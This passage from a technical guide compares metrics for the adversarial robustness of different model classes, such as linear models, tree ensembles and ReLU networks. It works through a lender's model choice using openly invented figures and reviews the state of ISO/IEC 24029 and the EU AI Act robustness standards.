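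The evaluator must also decide which errors count. Carlini and colleagues note that a malware filter's developers may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. Also counting harmless programs that get flagged as malicious would mix a security problem with errors that no attacker has a reason to cause.

For changes to the input, the distance should reflect what the attacker or accident can do. L∞ suits small changes to every feature, L0 suits large changes to a few features, and a weighted sum suits an attacker who spends money or effort on each change. Carlini and colleagues suggest that L0 may fit yes-or-no features better than L∞. In malware detection no norm may fit, because the attacker can change the program by any amount as long as it still does its damage.

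Features also need a common scale. One option is to scale each feature so that one unit is the largest plausible change. An ε of 1 then means that every feature is off by as much as it plausibly could be. Dividing by the range or the standard deviation gives units without this meaning.

### From access to bounds

An evaluator who has the full model should first try to compute r* exactly, with a time limit for each input. If a mixed-integer solver runs out of time, it usually still provides an upper bound on r*, from the best change it has found, and a proved lower bound.

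Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs to attacks wherever a proof is possible, though a proof covers only the inputs it was run on. For the upper bound, they recommend checking that doubling the attack's steps does not break more inputs. They also recommend starting the search from several random points, where at least ten has worked well in earlier research, and using different kinds of attack, since two versions of PGD tend to miss the same failures.

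Evaluators should combine results from several attacks input by input. Suppose one attack breaks 30 of 100 inputs and another breaks a different 30. Accuracy is 70% under each attack, but an attacker can use both, so robust accuracy is at most 40%. Reporting only the lowest accuracy under any single attack, here 70%, would leave out 30 failures.

An evaluator who can see only a model's labels or scores can still find an upper bound on its robustness with an attack that uses only those outputs. Randomised smoothing gives a lower bound, but only for the smoothed model. Anyone who will deploy the original should report only the upper bound and state that nobody has proved a lower bound.

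Choosing between model classes requires at least one test that runs on all of them. In *How do I assess model robustness?*, a handbook chapter from the AI Singapore programme, Kew lists attacks that use only a model's outputs as suitable for any model type, and attacks that use its internals as suitable only for specific types. But an attack that runs on every model may work better on some than on others.

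The evaluator can measure how much the label-only attack overstates r* for each model class by training a small model of each class on the same data, calculating its exact r* on about a hundred inputs, and running the attack on those inputs with the query budget planned for the full models. If the attack overstates r* by a factor of 2.5 on the small trees and 1.2 on the small network, the evaluator should conclude that the full trees are more robust only if their measured distance is more than 2.1 times the full network's.

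This check assumes that the attack's error is similar on the full-size models, which may not be true. It is sensible to reduce only the number of trees and keep their depth, since Gerlach and colleagues found that smaller forests of the same depth had similar typical robustness. Carlini and colleagues suggest a weaker check, running any new attack on a model already known to be fragile. This shows whether the attack can succeed at all, but not how much it overstates r*.

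### Recommended metrics

| Model class | Recommended metric | What it returns | What it needs | Metrics to avoid, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models | Margin divided by the matching norm of the weights | Exact r* | Weights | Attacks alone, which give only an upper bound on a number that a formula gives exactly |
| Kernel machines | A Lipschitz certificate, with gradient and score attacks | Lower and upper bounds on r* | Kernel, weights and stored training points | A single gradient attack, which may fail because of masking |
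| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the closest region with another label | Exact r* for one neighbour, usually an upper bound for more | Stored training points | Gradient attacks and CLEVER, because the gradient is zero or undefined |
| Single trees | Distance to the closest leaf box with another label | Exact r* in any norm | Every threshold | Gradient attacks and CLEVER, for the same reason |
| Tree ensembles | Mixed-integer program; for large ensembles, grouped cliques and LT-Attack | Exact r*, or lower and upper bounds | Structure of every tree | A label-only attack alone, which was about 35 times too high on one dataset |
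| ReLU networks | Exact verification if small; otherwise a certificate, AutoAttack and a tailored attack | Exact r*, or bounds on robust accuracy | Weights and gradients | CLEVER or PGD alone, because masking makes both too optimistic |
| Transformers with continuous inputs, such as images | AutoAttack and a tailored attack; smoothing if the smoothed model will be deployed | Upper bound on robust accuracy; certificate for the smoothed model | Gradients; many runs for smoothing | A global Lipschitz constant, which standard attention does not have |
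| Non-differentiable networks (quantised or spiking) | Attacks with several substitute gradients, plus score and label-only attacks | Upper bound on robust accuracy | The full model, including the steps that jump | CLEVER and plain PGD, because the true gradient is almost always zero |
| Generative classifiers | Smallest perturbation of the model's probabilities that flips the prediction | A robustness score for each prediction | Joint distribution, and discrete features for some versions | Epsilon-contamination of the whole distribution with continuous features, because it typically returns zero |
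| Language models | Attack success rate at several limits on attempts; share of questions answered correctly in every wording | A lower bound on risk; a consistency score | Outputs, and a judge whose errors the evaluator has measured | r* for free-text answers, because there is no single label to flip |

The metrics recommended for generative classifiers and language models measure something different from the other metrics. A naive Bayes classifier that faces an attacker still needs an r* measurement, and a language model that only sorts emails can be tested the same way as other classifiers.

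The right row depends on what the whole system computes, not on the model's name. For example, lenders often build credit scorecards by sorting each feature into bands, such as income from €2,000 to €3,000, and then fitting a logistic regression to the bands. The score does not change within a band, so the linear formula gives the wrong distance. Each feature adds a step function to the score, as in an ensemble of one-split trees, so the fast exact method for those ensembles under L∞ also works on the scorecard. Similarly, a ReLU network that rounds its inputs belongs in the row for non-differentiable networks.

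Some systems don't fit any row of the table. For example, if a system averages the scores of a neural network and a forest, a verifier built for only one of them can't verify the average. The evaluator can still run attacks that need only the system's outputs, or encode both models in one mixed-integer program if both are small.

### Signs that a metric does not fit

Three of the following four signs come from Carlini and colleagues, whose advice overlaps with the earlier audit by Athalye and colleagues. The other, about search limits, follows from Goodfellow's criticism of CLEVER.

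One line of code can check whether the gradients are all zero before running anything else. The gradient is always zero for a forest, but it can also be zero for a model with a nonzero slope, such as a logistic regression when the computer rounds its probability to exactly 1. Taking the gradient of the score before it becomes a probability solves the problem for the logistic regression but not for the forest.

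**A score may equal its search limit.** CLEVER returns its search radius R if it finds no steep slope within that distance, in which case the evaluator should run it again with a larger R. For the linear example with an r* of 0.71, an R of 0.5 gives a score of 0.5, and any larger R gives at most 0.71. For a model with masked gradients, the score keeps growing with R. Other metrics have similar limits. With 100,000 noisy copies and a σ of 0.5, no smoothing certificate can exceed 1.91, so a cluster of inputs at 1.91 reflects the number of copies. An average over such values is misleading, so the evaluator should also report the share of inputs at the limit.

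If accuracy does not fall to zero as ε grows, the attack is not working, because an attacker with no limit could replace the input with one from another class. Some limits on robustness are easy to calculate. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L∞ change of 0.5 can turn any image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. For MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image of a different digit is less than 9, and Carlini and colleagues conclude that no correct median robustness result can be higher.

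The rule needs care when some features can't change, because accuracy may then level off above zero. For example, a model may reject a borrower with three recent bankruptcies whatever income they claim. The evaluator can test the attack by letting every feature change. If accuracy then falls to zero, the attack can at least find large failures, and the plateau seen with some features fixed may be real.

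A label-only attack should not beat a gradient attack, because an attacker with gradients also has the labels. Carlini and colleagues consider it strong evidence of gradient masking when one does, and they recommend comparing the attacks on each input separately. For example, a gradient attack might break 400 inputs and a label-only attack 250. Those totals look normal, but 60 of the 250 might be inputs that the gradient attack missed, and it is worth checking whether those 60 have something in common.

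A model that passes all these checks may still have weaknesses that none of the attacks found. Carlini and colleagues say their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient. In particular, gradient-free attacks often fail on models that behave randomly, so finding no gap between gradient-based and gradient-free attacks proves little for those models.

### A lender with three candidates

Suppose a lender wants to predict which borrowers will default, using 20 features. The candidates are a logistic regression, an ensemble of 300 boosted trees and a ReLU network with two layers of 32 units. The lender trained all three, so it has full access to them. The figures that follow are invented.

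Applicants supply 12 of the features, such as income, rent and time in their job. The other eight come from official records and a credit bureau, and applicants can't change them. The lender worries about applicants who misstate their details and about a recession.

Applicants lie to get a loan, so the lender tests only whether borrowers who should be rejected stay rejected. It uses 1,000 past borrowers who defaulted. It sets each model's cut-off so that the model accepts 90% of the borrowers who repaid. Otherwise, a model could look robust by rejecting more people.

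To measure distance, the lender scales each feature so that one unit is the largest misstatement its staff would probably miss, such as €300 of monthly income or six months in a job. It uses L∞ with an ε of 1, which allows an applicant to misstate 12 features at once by up to one unit each, and it holds the other eight features fixed.

Fixing the eight features that cannot change can alter whether a decision counts as robust. For one borrower, the logistic regression's score is 1.2 on the "reject" side of the cut-off. The absolute weights add up to 3.0 over all 20 features but 1.0 over the 12 that can change, so r* is 1.2 and the rejection stands at an ε of 1. With all 20 features free, r* would be 0.4 and the same decision would look vulnerable. The solvers for the trees and the network fix the same eight features, which also shortens their run time.

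| Share of the 1,000 defaulters rejected | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| True data | 79% | 83% | 81% |
| Any change up to ε = 1, proved | 66% | 51% | 60% |
| Best attack using the model's internals, ε = 1 | 66% | 58% | 68% |
| Label-only attack, ε = 1 | 67% | 72% | 70% |

The logistic regression keeps exactly 66%, the network at least 60%, and the trees at most 58%, so the logistic regression and the network are both more robust than the trees on these borrowers. The bounds don't show which of those two is more robust.

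The logistic regression's 66% is within the network's range of 60% to 68%, so the lender runs the exact solver on the 80 borrowers between the network's two bounds. The solver proves 48 of these rejections safe and finds a successful change for the other 32. The network's share is then 64.8%, which is 1.2 points (12 borrowers) below the logistic regression's. If the two models disagree on 120 borrowers, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 points, so the lender should treat the models as equally robust.

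The label-only attack reverses the order and ranks the trees first. To check it, the lender trains a version with 20 trees, for which the exact share is 57%. The attack gives 71%, which is 14 points too high, while its error on the logistic regression is one point. The full models' label-only results differ by at most five points, less than the error on the 20-tree version, so the lender ignores their order.

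The attack can still be useful if the lender considers renting a fourth model, a credit score. Suppose that under the same label-only attack, the rented model still rejects only 55% of the defaulters. This is an upper bound on its robustness, so the logistic regression and the network are both more robust, however large the attack's error is. If the figure were 75%, the lender would learn almost nothing about the rented model's rank.

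To test the models for a recession, the lender runs all three on loans from an earlier recession, with the cut-offs unchanged. They reject 74%, 77% and 71% of the defaulters, in the order of the table. This comparison doesn't depend on how well an attack works, but the lender should also check how many good borrowers each model rejected, because a model that rejects nearly everyone in a recession will catch more defaulters.

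The trees are best on true data and in the recession, and worst against misstatements, so the choice depends on q, the share of defaulters who misstate their details in the most effective way. The trees' rejection rate for defaulters is two points higher than the network's on true data, but between 6.8 points (64.8 − 58) and 13.8 points (64.8 − 51) lower on manipulated data. If q is below 2 / 15.8, or about 13%, the trees reject more defaulters overall, even at their lower bound of 51%. The network rejects more if q is above 2 / 8.8, or about 23%, even if the trees reach their upper bound of 58%. Using more computing time to narrow the trees' bounds would help only if q is between 13% and 23%. The logistic regression overtakes the network only if q is above about 63%.

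Few applicants know the model well enough to find the most effective lie, so q is probably small and the lender would likely choose the trees. If two models disagree on 150 borrowers, the standard error of the gap between them is 1.2 points, so the lender should repeat the test with more borrowers before relying on the two-point gaps on true data.

### What the standards offer

The main international standards on this subject, the ISO/IEC 24029 series, cover only neural networks, so they would apply to one of the lender's three models.

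| Part | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods | Technical report, 2021 |
| 2 | Formal methods, which prove robustness properties | International standard, August 2023 |
| 3 | Statistical methods | Draft; voting closed by June 2026 |

CEN and CENELEC, two of the official European standards bodies, published the European edition of Part 1 as *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). Part 2 covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods (IEC, 2023). Tamponi and colleagues noted in November 2025 that it had not become a European standard.

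ISO (2025) circulated the draft of Part 3 in December 2025. It was still a draft in June 2026, when ISO listed it at stage 40.60, "close of voting". The draft requires developers to describe the conditions in which the network will operate, and to test each kind of change separately where possible and in meaningful combinations. They must also set and justify a threshold before the assessment, which stops them from picking an ε at which the network happens to do well.

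Some of the draft's measures, such as the drop in performance on changed data or the share of tests that a network fails, need only a model's outputs. They would work equally well on the lender's trees, though the scope excludes trees. However, a threshold on the drop, like a ratio, can favour a weak model that has little accuracy to lose.

The draft also includes a score based on Lipschitz constants and extreme value theory, the same approach as CLEVER. ISO recommends using such scores to compare models, not to assess one model in absolute terms. The evidence on CLEVER supports the warning against absolute assessment more than it supports using the scores for comparison. CLEVER and a strong attack ranked the same three ImageNet networks in different orders, so even comparisons between neural networks can be doubtful.

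The draft also lists the fast gradient sign method among the attacks that can measure adversarial robustness, although Carlini and colleagues warn against using that attack on its own. It treats low entropy (confident predictions) as a sign of higher robustness, but doubling a linear model's weights and constant makes it more confident without changing r*.

In the European Union, the lender also has a legal duty under the AI Act, which requires an appropriate level of robustness from high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. But Tamponi and colleagues point out that the Act gives no metrics or thresholds and leaves the detail to harmonised standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a system that meets a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers, and authorities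 would have to prove otherwise. Robustness is one of ten subjects on which the Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards.

The robustness standard is still at an early stage. CEN and CENELEC first combined robustness with accuracy in one draft, prEN 18229-2. Comments on that draft closed on 6 January 2026, according to *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025) from Serbia's standards institute, ISS. Each subject now has its own document. StandICT.eu, a European project that supports standards experts, lists transparency as Part 2 and accuracy as Part 4 in its *AI trustworthiness framework*. Robustness is now Part 5. The project page from the German standards body DIN, also titled *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date and DIN EN 18229-5 as the planned number, and lists no draft.

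Other parts are further ahead. The draft of Part 1, on logging, went to members for comment in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The first standard published in support of the Act was EN 18286, on quality management (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. It can help the lender organise and document its tests, but not choose a robustness metric.

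The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the standards were late. The duties moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legal 500's analysis, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), points out that these dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready. The lender may therefore have to justify its own choice of metric.

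Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards alone can fill this gap. They propose adding standards for each field of use and a shared collection of tested methods that developers can update. For now, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, offers a non-binding robustness guide. The guide cites prEN 18229-2 for accuracy and robustness, but that number now belongs to the part on transparency.
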